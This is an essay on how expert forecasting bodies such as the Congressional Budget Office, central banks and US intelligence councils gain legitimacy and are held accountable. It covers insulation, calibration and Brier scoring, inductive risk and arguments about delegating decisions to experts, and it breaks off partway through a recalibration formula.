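# Legitimacy and Accountability of Expert Forecasting Bodies in Technology Policy

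## What expert forecasting bodies are and how they are judged

In November 1995, US intelligence agencies concluded in the CIA's *Emerging Missile Threats to North America During the Next 15 Years* (1995) that no country beyond the declared nuclear powers would acquire a ballistic missile able to threaten Canada or the contiguous 48 states over the next 15 years. On 28 December, President Bill Clinton vetoed a defence bill that ordered a missile defence of all 50 states by 2003. His first objection, in *Message to the House of Representatives Returning Without Approval* (1995), was that the intelligence agencies foresaw no such missile threat in the coming decade.

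The analysts who made that forecast were unelected, and few people outside government could read their evidence, yet the president used the forecast to justify a choice about a technology costing tens of billions of dollars. When may governments base technology decisions on such forecasts without public deliberation, and who is accountable when the forecasts are wrong?

A forecasting body is an institution whose official task includes stating what is likely to happen, or what would happen under given conditions. Examples include intelligence councils, central banks, parliamentary budget offices and the United Nations' Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), most of which also do other work. This definition excludes private forecasters and betting markets, however good their records, because no government has given them the task.

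### Forecasts, projections and scenarios

A forecast states what will probably happen, as the 1995 missile judgement did. A projection states what follows if certain assumptions hold. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which supplies Congress with budget figures, produces projections every year. In the latest set, CBO (2026), federal debt rises to 120% of GDP in 2036 if tax and spending laws stay broadly as they are. A scenario describes one possible future with no probability attached. The glossary in the IPCC's *Annex I* describes scenarios as "neither predictions nor forecasts". For example, in the scenario SSP5-8.5, the extra energy trapped by greenhouse gases and other human influences reaches roughly 8.5 watts per square metre by the end of the century.

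In practice, forecasts, projections and scenarios are combined. *Climate projection*, a page from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, defines a climate projection as the simulated response of the climate to a scenario, so scientists need a scenario before they can project anything. CBO bases its budget projections on an economic forecast.

The labels matter because they determine what counts as an error. CBO's analysts do not try to predict how Congress will amend the law, so if Congress cuts taxes next year and the debt overshoots, the projection was not wrong. That is fair, but readers can take the projection as a forecast even though CBO says it isn't one. The missile estimate had roughly the opposite problem, because it stated its main conclusion unconditionally even though it noted that it had not considered alternative economic or political futures, including a reunified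 Korea.

### Insulation

Insulation means the rules that stop elected politicians from interfering with a body's staff, budget or conclusions. Politicians sometimes want such limits on themselves so that they cannot later break a promise for short-term gain. Economists call this motive credible commitment.

According to CBO's *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office* (2026), the Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate jointly choose the agency's director, and the law requires them to do so without regard to party. The director hires the rest of the staff, about 270 people, solely on professional competence. Many countries have similar offices, known as independent fiscal institutions. Commenting on a bill to create one in Northern Ireland, OECD (2025), an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich democracies, objected that the bill set no professional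 qualifications for members. It added that many countries require a second authority, such as a parliamentary budget committee, to approve each choice.

Tenure protects officials once they are in the job. CBO's director serves a renewable four-year term. Governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, serve 14 years, and the president may remove them only "for cause" (National Constitution Center, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). In June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld this protection by five votes to four (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors*, 2026). On the same day it let presidents dismiss the heads of other independent agencies at will, even where statutes restrict removal (AP, *Supreme Court says Fed's Lisa Cook can keep her job for now*, 2026). The head of a new forecasting agency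 in the US executive branch would therefore probably lack secure tenure.

Funding is a less visible way to influence a forecasting body. *IFIs 2024*, a survey of fiscal institutions in OECD countries, associates financial independence with multi-year funding commitments and a separate line in the national budget. CBO has no such multi-year commitment and depends on Congress for an appropriation every year.

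Rules on publication protect a body's conclusions. If a member of Congress requests a report from CBO, dislikes where it is heading and withdraws the request, CBO still publishes it once the work is substantially complete. The requester gets a copy 24 hours early. Secrecy can protect conclusions too, but it has a greater drawback. Politicians find it hard to campaign against evidence they cannot quote, but outside experts cannot correct it either. Auditors quoted the main missile judgement in open testimony within about a year, but the copy of the full estimate that the CIA released in 2024 still has redactions.

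### Four degrees of influence

How much of this protection a body should have depends partly on how much its forecasts influence decisions. A forecast has the least influence when officials weigh it alongside other considerations and may ignore it. CBO, for example, describes its cost estimates as advisory.

A forecast may instead create a presumption, settling the matter unless someone with authority overrides it. CBO's baseline comes close, because Congress uses it as the benchmark for determining whether a bill is subject to budget enforcement. But a member still has to raise the objection, and the Budget Committees, not CBO, enforce the rules. A forecast has more force when lawmakers have decided in advance what action it will trigger, so that nobody has to make a new decision. It has the most force when the same body makes both the forecast and the decision, as when a central bank forecasts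 inflation and then sets the interest rate.

The missile case illustrates the differences between these arrangements. Clinton was free to disregard the estimate. If the estimate had carried a presumption, he would have had to justify any departure from it, perhaps in writing to Congress. If it had been a trigger, a statute would have required deployment as soon as the agencies revised their estimate to put the threat within, say, ten years. If the agencies could have ordered interceptors themselves, the dispute between the president and Congress would have had no formal role in the decision.

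Courts sometimes limit how much weight a forecast may carry in a decision. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) describes how the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending, but forbade them to treat its score as the determinative factor in a sentence. Such a limit establishes who may reject a forecast, but those people may still follow it, and an advisory number can easily decide a vote when there is no competing estimate.

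### Legitimacy and accountability

People confuse two senses of legitimacy. A body has normative legitimacy if people have good moral reasons to accept its authority, and empirical legitimacy if they do accept it. It can have either without the other. Rost uses a demanding version of the normative sense, which requires that the people bound by a decision be able to assess the reasons for it and judge whether reasonable people could accept them. A secret estimate does badly on this test even if it is entirely sound.

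Managers at the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) hire people who can be objective and whom others will see as objective. They make no policy recommendations, on the ground that policy choices involve value judgements. This removes the most visible value judgements, but perhaps not all of them. How much evidence an analyst should demand before issuing a warning depends on whether a false alarm or a missed danger would do more harm, a problem philosophers call inductive risk.

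Accountability is a narrower idea than legitimacy. Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, treats it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office, and breaks it into three parts:

- Information: the actor has an obligation to tell the forum what it did, and to explain and justify it.
- Debate: the forum can question the actor, both about the adequacy of the information and about the conduct itself.
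- Consequences: the forum passes judgement, and the actor may suffer or benefit from the result.

For Bovens, an actor can be accountable without suffering consequences, as long as consequences are possible. They may be informal, such as a ruined reputation, and they may come from someone other than the forum, as when auditors expose waste and parliament then puts pressure on a minister. Bovens excludes publishing data from the definition, because no particular forum has to scrutinise it, and consulting the public beforehand, because an actor can only account for what it has already done.

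CBO meets the first two conditions fairly easily. Its staff publish comparisons of past projections with what happened, and its director appears before committees, as when Swagel (2026), in *The Budget and Economic Outlook*, presented the newest figures to a Senate subcommittee in March. The third condition, consequences, is harder to meet. Congressional leaders can decline to reappoint a director and Congress can cut CBO's budget, but they can do so over an unwelcome forecast as easily as over a bad one, which is what insulation is meant to prevent. Insulation therefore conflicts with accountability mostly on the third condition, since a body can have secure staff and still explain itself.

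The review of the missile estimate met problems earlier, at the information stage. In *Foreign Missile Threats*, Davis (1996) testified for the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditors, that the Director of Central Intelligence had declined to cooperate with their review. The auditors could not examine the supporting documents or talk to the officials concerned. The director's office argued that the review went against the oversight arrangements Congress had set up for intelligence, in effect that the auditors were the wrong forum.

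### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

A forum can rarely tell from a single outcome whether a forecast was bad, because an event with a 20% chance still happens one time in five. To judge fairly, it has to look at many forecasts together.

A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time, and likewise at other levels. In *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, Lehner, Michelson and Adelman (2010) checked the calibration of ten documents, two of them US intelligence estimates and the rest from commercial publishers. The forecasts were expressed in words rather than numbers, so reviewers first inferred the probabilities that the wording conveyed. Subject experts who had not seen the forecasts then judged whether the events had occurred. Of 34 events at the 80% level, 28 happened, or 82%. At the 60% level, only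 7 of 15 happened, or 47%. Across all levels, the gap between inferred probabilities and actual frequencies averaged about ten percentage points, with slight overconfidence. Lehner and colleagues warn that two intelligence estimates are far too few to show that an intelligence service forecasts well, but the study shows that outsiders can score such documents.

Calibration alone is easy to achieve and can be useless. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell wet days from dry ones. This forecaster lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. A forecaster can also have perfect discrimination but poor calibration, for example by giving 60% to everything that happens and 40% to everything that does not. Those probabilities are much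 too close to 50%.

The Brier score reflects both qualities in one number. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ(*p* − *o*)²

Suppose a body gives three events probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, and the first two happen while the third does not. The squared gaps between forecast and outcome are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.04, and their average is 0.14/3, or about 0.047. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. If the first event had not happened, its squared gap would have been 0.81 and the average about 0.31, so one confident error would have made the body's score worse than answering 0.5 throughout.

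The score also rewards honesty. If an analyst believes an event has probability *b* but announces *p*, the analyst's expected score is *b*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *b*)*p*², which is smallest when *p* equals *b*. An analyst who shades the number to please a minister should therefore expect a worse score.

Scores depend on how hard the questions were, so the scores of bodies that answered different questions are not comparable. They also depend on how individual answers are combined. For example, many people repeated the claim that the best amateur forecasters beat US intelligence analysts by 30%. In the Institute for Progress' *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin traced this claim to a study that had combined the amateurs' answers with a better technique than the analysts'. On a fair comparison, the advantage fell to 10% and was not statistically significant.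 A Brier score also counts missing a catastrophe and missing a trivial event as equal errors, although any government would consider missing the catastrophe worse.

### Why some forecasts resist scoring

The most obvious obstacle to judging forecasters by results is time. The missile forecast covered 15 years, while the decision it supported took less than two months. If a forum had waited for the result, most of the people it was judging would have left their posts.

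Forecasts of rare events are even harder to judge, because even a long wait yields little evidence. The same estimate described an unauthorised launch of Russian or Chinese missiles as a remote possibility. If the true risk were 1% a year, the chance of 15 years without such a launch would be about 86%; if it were 5%, the chance would be about 46%. Fifteen years without a launch would therefore only weakly favour the lower figure, yet the two figures might justify very different spending on defences.

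Vague wording lets a forecaster avoid being judged on accuracy. Davis reported a former senior intelligence official's view that one reader may take a "small but significant" chance to mean one in a hundred and another may take it to mean one in five. Lehner and colleagues suspect that analysts also reinterpret their own past forecasts, remembering "may occur" as "probable" if the event happened and "improbable" if it did not. They attribute this to how memory works, not to dishonesty. Reviewers can partly address the problem by inferring probabilities from the text. If they infer very different numbers, that is evidence that the sentence meant very little.

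Some forecasts change their own outcome. If an agency warns of an attack, the government acts, and no attack comes, it is unclear whether the warning was wrong. Analysts call this the paradox of warning, and some cite it as a reason not to measure accuracy. Lehner and colleagues reply that the size of the effect can be tested by sorting forecasts by whether they affected events and comparing the groups. They saw no sign of the effect in their own data. They add that useful early warnings mostly concern unlikely events, so a forecaster who gives such events "a small chance" is well calibrated if most of them do not happen.

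This is a good reply for political analysis that few officials act on, but it is weaker where a forecast strongly influences decisions. Suppose an accident has a 60% chance if the government does nothing and a 10% chance if it intervenes, and the government intervenes whenever the official forecast exceeds 50%. If the body forecasts 60%, the government intervenes and the true chance drops to 10%. If it forecasts 10%, the government does nothing and the true chance is 60%. No single number the body could publish would be calibrated. It can avoid this problem by publishing a figure for each course of action, but then it is making projections, and events will test only the one for the course the government takes.

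Forecasts can also fulfil themselves, which may be more troubling for legitimacy. Suppose a technology has an 80% chance of success if investors fund it and a 20% chance if they don't, and they will fund it only if an official body calls its success likely. Forecasts of 80% and 20% would then both be accurate, so no accuracy score can show which one the body should publish. Over many such cases, the body could earn an excellent record with either forecast while in effect choosing which technologies get built.

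## Arguments for and against letting expert forecasts decide

Even if a body forecasts extremely well, its supporters must explain why its forecasts should settle decisions that elected politicians could make themselves. They usually argue that experts know more than politicians and that politicians find it hard to keep long-term promises. Trym Fjørtoft (2023), in *Inductive Risk and the Legitimacy of Non-Majoritarian Institutions*, notes that these two arguments often appear together. In 2002, for instance, the European Commission praised independent EU agencies for "purely technical evaluations of very high quality" unaffected by political considerations. But the two arguments support rather different arrangements.

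### Better knowledge

Modern governments cannot regulate medicines or nuclear reactors without specialists. Holst and Molander treat this dependence as a basic fact of modern democracy in *Public deliberation and the fact of expertise*. Advocates of insulating experts from politics start from this dependence and argue that citizens deserve decisions based on sound knowledge, that specialised agencies have more of it than legislatures do, and that political pressure distorts specialists' conclusions. They conclude that governments should hand certain decisions to experts and keep politicians from interfering.

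The weak step in this argument is the last one. Paul Tucker, a former central banker, argues in The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy* that expertise cannot justify making an agency independent, because experts could publish their advice and leave politicians to decide.

Tucker is right about decisions, but the argument from knowledge does support protecting the people who write forecasts, because published advice is of little use if a minister can dictate it. The Congressional Budget Office works roughly this way, with protected staff and estimates that Congress may ignore. Defenders of expert rule could reply that politicians often ignore good advice. That is true, but politicians sometimes have good reasons, since a forecast of how many people a chemical will harm does not determine who should bear that harm or who should pay for a substitute.

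### Credible commitment

The argument from commitment supports handing decisions to experts. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a government can choose the best available policy at every moment and still do worse than if it had committed to a rule in advance. Economists call this the time-inconsistency problem.

Their main example assumes that unemployment falls below its natural rate only when inflation is higher than people expected:

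*u* = *u\** + λ(*πᵉ* − *π*)

Here *u* is unemployment, *u\** its natural rate, *π* inflation, *πᵉ* expected inflation and λ a positive constant. For illustration, let the natural rate be 6% and λ be 0.5. Suppose the government dislikes unemployment and inflation, especially high inflation, and so wants to keep its loss, *u* + *π*²/16, as low as possible.

| | Government delivers 0% inflation | Government delivers 4% inflation |
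|---|---|---|
| People expect 0% | Unemployment 6%, loss 6 | Unemployment 4%, loss 5 |
| People expect 4% | Unemployment 8%, loss 8 | Unemployment 6%, loss 7 |

Whatever inflation rate people expect, the government's best choice is to deliver 4%. But people can work this out, so they expect 4% and build it into wages and prices. The country ends up with the same unemployment it would have had with stable prices, plus inflation, for a loss of 7. If the government could bind itself to 0% and people believed it, the loss would be 6.

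The problem arises even though Kydland and Prescott's policymakers know what effects their actions will have and consider the whole future. Stokey's (2003) *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* stresses that it also arises without conflicting interests, even if every household is identical.

Technology policy has similar problems. Once someone has invented a product, the efficient policy is to let everybody copy it, but inventors who expect that will invent less. Kydland and Prescott also describe a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built. People build anyway, because they know the government will put up dams and levees to protect the houses once they are built.

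However, these examples show only that politicians should sometimes bind themselves, which they can often do without experts. A patent law that fixes the length of protection commits the government without any forecasting body. An independent agency is more useful where circumstances are too unpredictable for a simple rule, as with interest rates. Independent forecasters are also useful where politicians could hide a broken promise by distorting a forecast. For example, a finance minister who has promised to balance the budget can appear to do so by assuming faster growth.

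Many technology decisions do not tempt a government to break its word. When Clinton and Congress fought over missile defence in 1995, they disagreed about the threat and about how much it was worth spending to meet it. An independent agency would have settled the disagreement by taking the decision away from them, which is harder to justify than helping a government keep its word.

### Tucker's criteria for delegation

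Tucker therefore tries to state when commitment is a good enough reason. The criteria apply to agencies that take decisions and are insulated from both the executive and the legislature. According to the list that Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints from Tucker's book *Unelected Power* (2018), politicians should delegate to such an agency only after wide public debate, and only if:

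1. They can specify the goal.
2. Society's preferences are reasonably stable and concern a major social cost.
3. The government has trouble committing credibly to a settled policy.
4. People can confidently expect the agency's instruments to work, and a community of relevant experts exists outside it.
5. The agency will not have to make big choices about distribution or society's values, or shift political power materially.
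6. The legislature can oversee how the agency does its job and, separately, whether the whole arrangement works.
7. Society can give officials enough esteem or prestige to bind them to the goal.

The esteem condition explains why an agency would keep a promise that politicians would break. Its officials do not need to win elections, and they lose their reputation if they miss a goal that everyone can see. A vague goal would remove this pressure, which is one reason Tucker wants objectives that outsiders can monitor.

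Few new technologies would qualify for this kind of delegation, because people have not settled what they want from them, regulators have not tested their policy tools, and the choices often create large winners and losers. Tucker considers opinion on environmental policy too divided for such delegation, and thinks the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has too much delegated power and objectives that are too vague.

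The criteria apply less to bodies that only advise. But one of Tucker's accompanying design rules would suit such bodies, namely that agencies should publish enough data for outsiders to evaluate their forecasts afterwards.

The ban on big value choices only works if people can tell a value choice from a technical one. Tucker concedes that no neat line separates politics from administration, and philosophers of science have argued the same about values and research.

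### Inductive risk

Richard Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that because evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, scientists who accept one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. Scientists should want much more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects, because a mistake about the drug would be far more serious. Rudner also wondered what probability of avoiding an uncontrollable chain reaction the Manhattan Project scientists had required before the first atomic explosion, and why they thought it was high enough.

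Heather Douglas has done the most to develop this argument since. *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* recounts how philosophers tried to keep values out of hypothesis testing until several of them noticed, in the 1950s and 1960s, that they could not exclude values completely even there. Douglas finds the same risk of error at earlier stages of research, since a method may be unreliable, a data point may be wrong, or an interpretation may rest on a false assumption. Douglas argues that researchers should consider the harm such errors could do to people. They may use values to help decide how much evidence is enough, but not as evidence.

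Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses, rather than accept or reject them, and let other people decide what to do. Suppose a laboratory tests a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. A doctor who wants to inoculate children needs more confidence in the batch than a vet who wants to inoculate pet monkeys. If the laboratory declares the batch safe or unsafe, it will serve one of them badly, but if it reports a probability, each can decide according to what is at stake.

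Jeffrey's approach leads to a simple decision rule. Suppose a government may suspend a new pesticide that could be destroying pollinators. Suspending a harmless pesticide costs *C*, leaving a harmful one on sale costs *L*, and the right decision costs nothing. If the probability of harm is *p*, the expected cost of suspending is (1 − *p*)*C* and the expected cost of doing nothing is *pL*. The government should suspend the pesticide when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, that is, when

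*p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*)

If missing the harm would be nine times as bad as a needless suspension (*L* = 9*C*), the threshold is 10%. If the two mistakes are equally bad (*L* = *C*), it is 50%. Suppose the official forecast is 20%, and a beekeeper and a farmer both accept it. The beekeeper thinks *L* = 9*C* and will want the pesticide suspended, because the expected loss is 1.8*C* from doing nothing and only 0.8*C* from suspending it. The farmer thinks *L* = *C* and will want it left on sale, because the expected loss from doing nothing is then only 0.2*C*, while the expected loss from suspending it is still 0.8*C*.

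How a body reports its conclusions therefore matters. If it publishes the 20% forecast, politicians can argue about the consequences. If it only issues warnings and doesn't issue one in this case, it has in effect set the threshold above 20% for everyone, perhaps without anyone outside the body knowing.

Rudner anticipated the suggestion that experts could avoid value judgements by reporting probabilities. He objected that scientists who state that a probability is 20% are accepting the hypothesis that it is 20%. Jeffrey answered that they need not accept that hypothesis either, but admitted that the objection was among the strongest against the suggestion and that the difficulties might be fatal.

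Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that earlier critics found faults in Rudner's argument, but repairs it and concludes that, for practical reasons, advisers still have to make value judgements. Fjørtoft adds that experts are often uncertain about the probability itself. If the evidence is compatible with any probability from 10% to 20%, they have to choose what to report.

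Kurtulmuş, in *Science-Based Policymaking*, shows how such choices can compound. A coastal city is considering better sea defences, and its citizens want moderate caution. Climate scientists put the chance of a damaging rise in sea level at 15% but report 18% to be safe. Economists put the damage at $125 million but report $150 million for the same reason. The city multiplies the reported figures and gets an expected loss of $27 million. That is 44% higher than the $18.75 million implied by the central estimates, although each group added only 20%. If the defences cost $22 million and would prevent all the damage, the added caution would determine whether they were worth building, which neither group would have intended.

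Jeffrey's reply works best for bodies that make many similar forecasts and soon learn the outcomes. A weather service that kept reporting 18% when it believed 15% would eventually prove badly calibrated. A single forecast about an unfamiliar technology can't be checked this way, so experts can adjust the number towards caution or optimism without anyone noticing. Even when forecasts can be checked, somebody has to decide which harms to forecast.

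### Fjørtoft's measure of democratic input

The need for public influence over expert work might depend on how much value judgements enter into it. Fjørtoft argues that an institution needs more democratic input on values the more inductive risk it carries. That risk grows with the uncertainty of the institution's knowledge and the consequences of its mistakes. The consequences depend on how serious the subject is and how much power the institution has, so a body whose forecast triggers action would need more input than one that only advises.

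Fjørtoft uses "value input" to mean that the public's values should guide experts when they weigh one kind of error against another, not that scientific questions should be put to a vote. A body might learn those values from surveys or deliberative forums. Disclosing its value judgements may be enough for an agency when risk is low, but it cannot rely on claims to neutral expertise alone when risk is high. Fjørtoft places Frontex, the EU's border agency, in the high-risk group because its staff assess migration risks that are notoriously hard to predict and their assessments can lead to intervention at a border.

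Central banks fall in between. The usual case for their independence relies on the theory that unemployment returns to a natural rate whatever the long-run rate of inflation, so keeping inflation very low does little harm. The table above is based on this theory, so unemployment is 6% in both cases where people's expectations prove right.

But the theory could be wrong. Fjørtoft cites an estimate by the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller that, if there is a long-run trade-off between inflation and unemployment, a zero-inflation target would leave 2.3 million more Americans out of work and cost over $400 billion a year in lost output. Fjørtoft also cites the philosopher Gabriele Contessa, who argues in a study that the Bank of Canada caused or worsened a recession in the 1990s by narrowly pursuing price stability. These examples support the view that central bankers should be able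 to appeal openly to democratic values, instead of presenting every choice as a technical matter of price stability. One disputed episode cannot overturn the case for independent central banks, and Fjørtoft does not claim that it does.

Some would argue instead that high stakes are a reason to give the public less influence. A mistake about nuclear safety could kill thousands of people, and the public is more likely than experts to get the answer wrong. Fjørtoft replies that this argument confuses independence with freedom from values. Experts can remain independent and keep sole responsibility for the factual claims, while the public's values determine which errors the experts try hardest to avoid. On this view, public input on values does not reduce accuracy.

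The distinction is sound, but the conclusion seems too optimistic. Ministers who gain a formal say over how much evidence justifies a warning can use it to suppress warnings they dislike. The legislature could guard against this by stating how harmful each of the two errors is relative to the other before anyone knows the forecast. Tucker proposes something similar for finance, where the law could limit how often the country should expect a severe crisis. Even then, experts would have to supply much of the information about how harmful each error would be, as the economists did in the sea-defence example.

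Fjørtoft also leaves open how to set the thresholds between low, medium and high risk, and which procedures for gathering values would work. The measure therefore gives a government little help in designing a forecasting body, though it is useful for criticising one that claims to be purely technical.

### Guardianship and the step from expertise to authority

Other critics object to expert rule even when the experts' judgements are excellent. The political scientist Robert Dahl called government by a specially qualified minority "guardianship". In his account, guardians would need to know what is good for the public, know how to achieve it and have the will to pursue it. Dahl developed the idea in a book on nuclear weapons, and had worried about the subject since the early atomic age. Arms Control Wonk (2016) quotes an early essay in which he complained that secrecy had given a few people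 control over decisions that mattered enormously to many others.

Holst and Molander find four objections to expert power in Dahl's work and consider most of them weaker than they look:

- *People disagree about who the experts are.* Holst and Molander reply that a blurred boundary is still a boundary, and that any modern democracy has to identify experts somehow.
- *Political decisions involve morality, and nobody is a moral expert.* They answer that once people have decided which effects of a toxin count as bad, measuring those effects is a fairly technical job. They also think that some people are better than others at moral reasoning, though this does not give them higher moral status.
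- *Experts are biased and make mistakes.* They agree, but deny that laypeople are therefore just as likely to be right.
- *Experts may serve their own interests.* They agree with this too, and look for institutions that would limit the damage.

The reply about morality is the least convincing. Holst and Molander themselves accept Rudner's point that someone must decide how much evidence is enough to establish an effect, so some value judgements remain after the public has defined the harm. And skill in moral argument does not give anyone the right to decide how much risk other people should bear.

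The philosopher David Estlund disputes that last step. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he imagines an expert who is right about what the law should be and concludes that they should therefore rule. He replies, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He argues that expertise justifies authority only if a wide range of reasonable people, including those who are mistaken about the issue, could accept the claim to expertise. He doubts that any claim to superior political knowledge would meet this standard. For example, reasonable people might suspect that highly educated voters share some hidden bias that outweighs their extra knowledge.

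Estlund was replying to the economist Bryan Caplan, who wanted economists to have more power over policy. In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Caplan objected that "because I know best" is a better reason than "because there are more of us". The philosopher Mulligan argues that Estlund's test would rule out democracy too, since reasonable people can object to any political system. Estlund defends majority rule on the grounds that it does not permanently place some people under the authority of others. Landa and Pevnick (2019) doubt that this defence supports representative democracy, even if it supports direct democracy.

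These objections damage Estlund's defence of democracy more than his criticism of experts. Even if majorities also lack a perfect title to rule, it doesn't follow that accuracy gives a forecaster one. But few forecasting bodies claim authority on the basis of accuracy. Their power comes from statutes that elected politicians passed and can repeal. Moore (2020) argues in *Three Models of Democratic Expertise* that both sides spend too much time on an imaginary system of pure expert rule, when the practical problem is how to organise experts within a democracy.

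Dahl also warned that delegation could turn into "quasi-guardianship". The legislature may keep the right to revoke a body's powers but not know enough to tell when it should. Dahl proposed a panel of ordinary citizens who would question the experts.

### Holding experts to account

Holst and Molander propose three kinds of safeguard. The first governs how experts behave. Rules can require them to publish their evidence, and governments can decline to reappoint people with poor records or a stake in the result. The second exposes experts' judgements to review by peers, experts in other disciplines, officials, legislators and the public, who can ask what a model assumes and what the experts do not know. The third improves the conditions in which experts work. Governments can appoint teams with varied training and views, because people who think alike tend to overlook the same errors.

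Holst and Molander tested whether these ideas are realistic by comparing them with the European Commission's rules on expert advice. The Commission already required experts to cite evidence, point out uncertainty and disclose conflicts of interest. Holst and Molander would add penalties for sloppy work. They would also seek diverse views in routine cases, whereas the Commission emphasised diverse views mainly in uncertain and disputed cases. The comparison suggests that a government could adopt the safeguards, but it is not evidence that they make experts more accurate. Holst and Molander also acknowledge that practice may fall short of the rules.

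Openness also has drawbacks. Moore warns that experts under public scrutiny may do what laypeople consider appropriate instead of what they themselves think would work. Their knowledge may also include skills they cannot fully put into words.

Experts and governments can also manipulate advice without lying. Kurtulmuş imagines a city choosing between parks and bike lanes that would improve health equally. Advisers who prefer bike lanes mention their environmental benefits and leave out the larger economic benefits of parks. This lets the advisers determine the result even though the government makes the decision. Governments can manipulate the public in a similar way by asking advisers only convenient questions. They can also claim to be "following the science" and so avoid blame for their own choices. A British parliamentary inquiry found that during the COVID-19 pandemic, some scientists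 began to fear that ministers were using them in this way.

Kurtulmuş wants the public to judge a government by the evidence it had when it acted, and suggests rules that would fix in advance which effects advisers must assess. This also helps divide responsibility. The forecasting body should answer for the quality and completeness of its forecast, and ministers for what they asked and how they used the answer. If the body also makes the decision, it has to answer for both the forecast and the decision, and legislators have to answer for giving it that power.

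Forecasters are in one respect easier to hold to account than most experts, because laypeople can check whether a prediction came true. Moore discusses the philosopher Alvin Goldman's example of an astronomer who predicts an eclipse. A layperson who cannot follow the calculation can still see whether the eclipse happens on time. When a forecast is about a technology 15 years away, a forum cannot wait for the outcome and has to judge the methods and assumptions, usually with help from other experts.

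## National intelligence estimates

A National Intelligence Estimate is the most formal judgement that US intelligence agencies give their government on a foreign question. The missile forecast of 1995 was one. Presidents and members of Congress may ignore an estimate, but few of them can check it. The evidence is secret and no outside body has the same sources, so they mostly have to trust the procedure behind it.

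### How agencies write an estimate

The National Intelligence Council produces the estimates. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Intelligence Council (NIC)*, the council consists of about 18 senior analysts and policy experts appointed by the Director of National Intelligence. The director heads the intelligence agencies and answers to the president. The director can dismiss council members at will, so they have far less protection from removal than a Federal Reserve governor.

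The Council on Foreign Relations' *National Intelligence Estimates* describes how an estimate is produced. A senior official, a military commander or the chair of a congressional committee requests one, or the National Intelligence Council starts one itself, and the director of national intelligence authorises it. A council officer writes terms of reference, which set the questions, the drafting duties and the timetable. A lead drafter then writes a draft, which agency experts comment on before meeting to argue over the wording. The CIA's clandestine service checks the sources. Finally, a board of senior agency representatives, chaired by the director, approves the estimate and sends it to the president, senior officials and Congress.

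Agencies that disagree can record a dissent in the text or a footnote. Dissents matter because a majority may outvote the agency that knows most about the subject. Agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, even among as many as 17 agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* quotes a 2004 review for the CIA, which found that the drafters were usually the same analysts whose earlier papers the estimate drew on, and that they added little independent knowledge.

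### Words for probability

Since 2015, Intelligence Community Directive 203 has told analysts which words to use for which probabilities. The directive, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and allows two sets of terms:

| Probability | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
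| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

Forecasts that use these ranges can be scored for accuracy, but the ranges are sometimes too wide to guide a decision. For example, a government that would pay for a defence once the chance of attack passed 30% could not decide whether to pay from the word "unlikely" alone, because its range includes probabilities both above and below 30%.

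Analysts may also state their confidence, which is how sound they think the basis for a judgement is. Someone can be highly confident that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. The directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. Analysts confuse them too, and in 2019 researchers at the National Intelligence University found that agencies still disagreed about what justified high, moderate or low confidence, and that most products seemed to default to "moderate".

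It is also unclear how often analysts use the scale. A practitioner who had written and edited thousands of assessments said in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny percentage followed the directive's framework. That is one person's experience, but it fits a long history of reluctance. The Defense Intelligence Agency tried printing percentages in 1976 and then stopped.

### How accurate intelligence forecasts are

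The best evidence comes from Mandel and Barnes (2014), *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, which scored forecasts by 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government between 2005 and 2011. The analysts gave each unconditional forecast a probability in the internal version of the report, unless the wording was too vague to translate into a number. Two experts from outside the analysts' division later determined what had happened. They could not settle about a fifth of the cases, usually because the forecast was imprecise. After these and some smaller exclusions, 1,514 forecasts remained.

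The analysts put 94% of these on the right side of 50%. Their Brier score was 0.074, which Mandel and Barnes split into parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016

The uncertainty term is the score a forecaster would get by giving every event the same probability, equal to the share of all events that happened. The analysts' discrimination, or ability to separate events that happened from those that didn't, reduced this score by 76%. Their miscalibration added little to it. Their stated probabilities typically differed from actual frequencies by about 13 percentage points.

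Most of that gap was underconfidence: the analysts' probabilities were too close to 50%. Mandel and Barnes showed that a simple formula could correct this by replacing each probability *f* with

*t* = *fᵃ* / (*fᵃ* + (1 − *f*)*ᵃ*)

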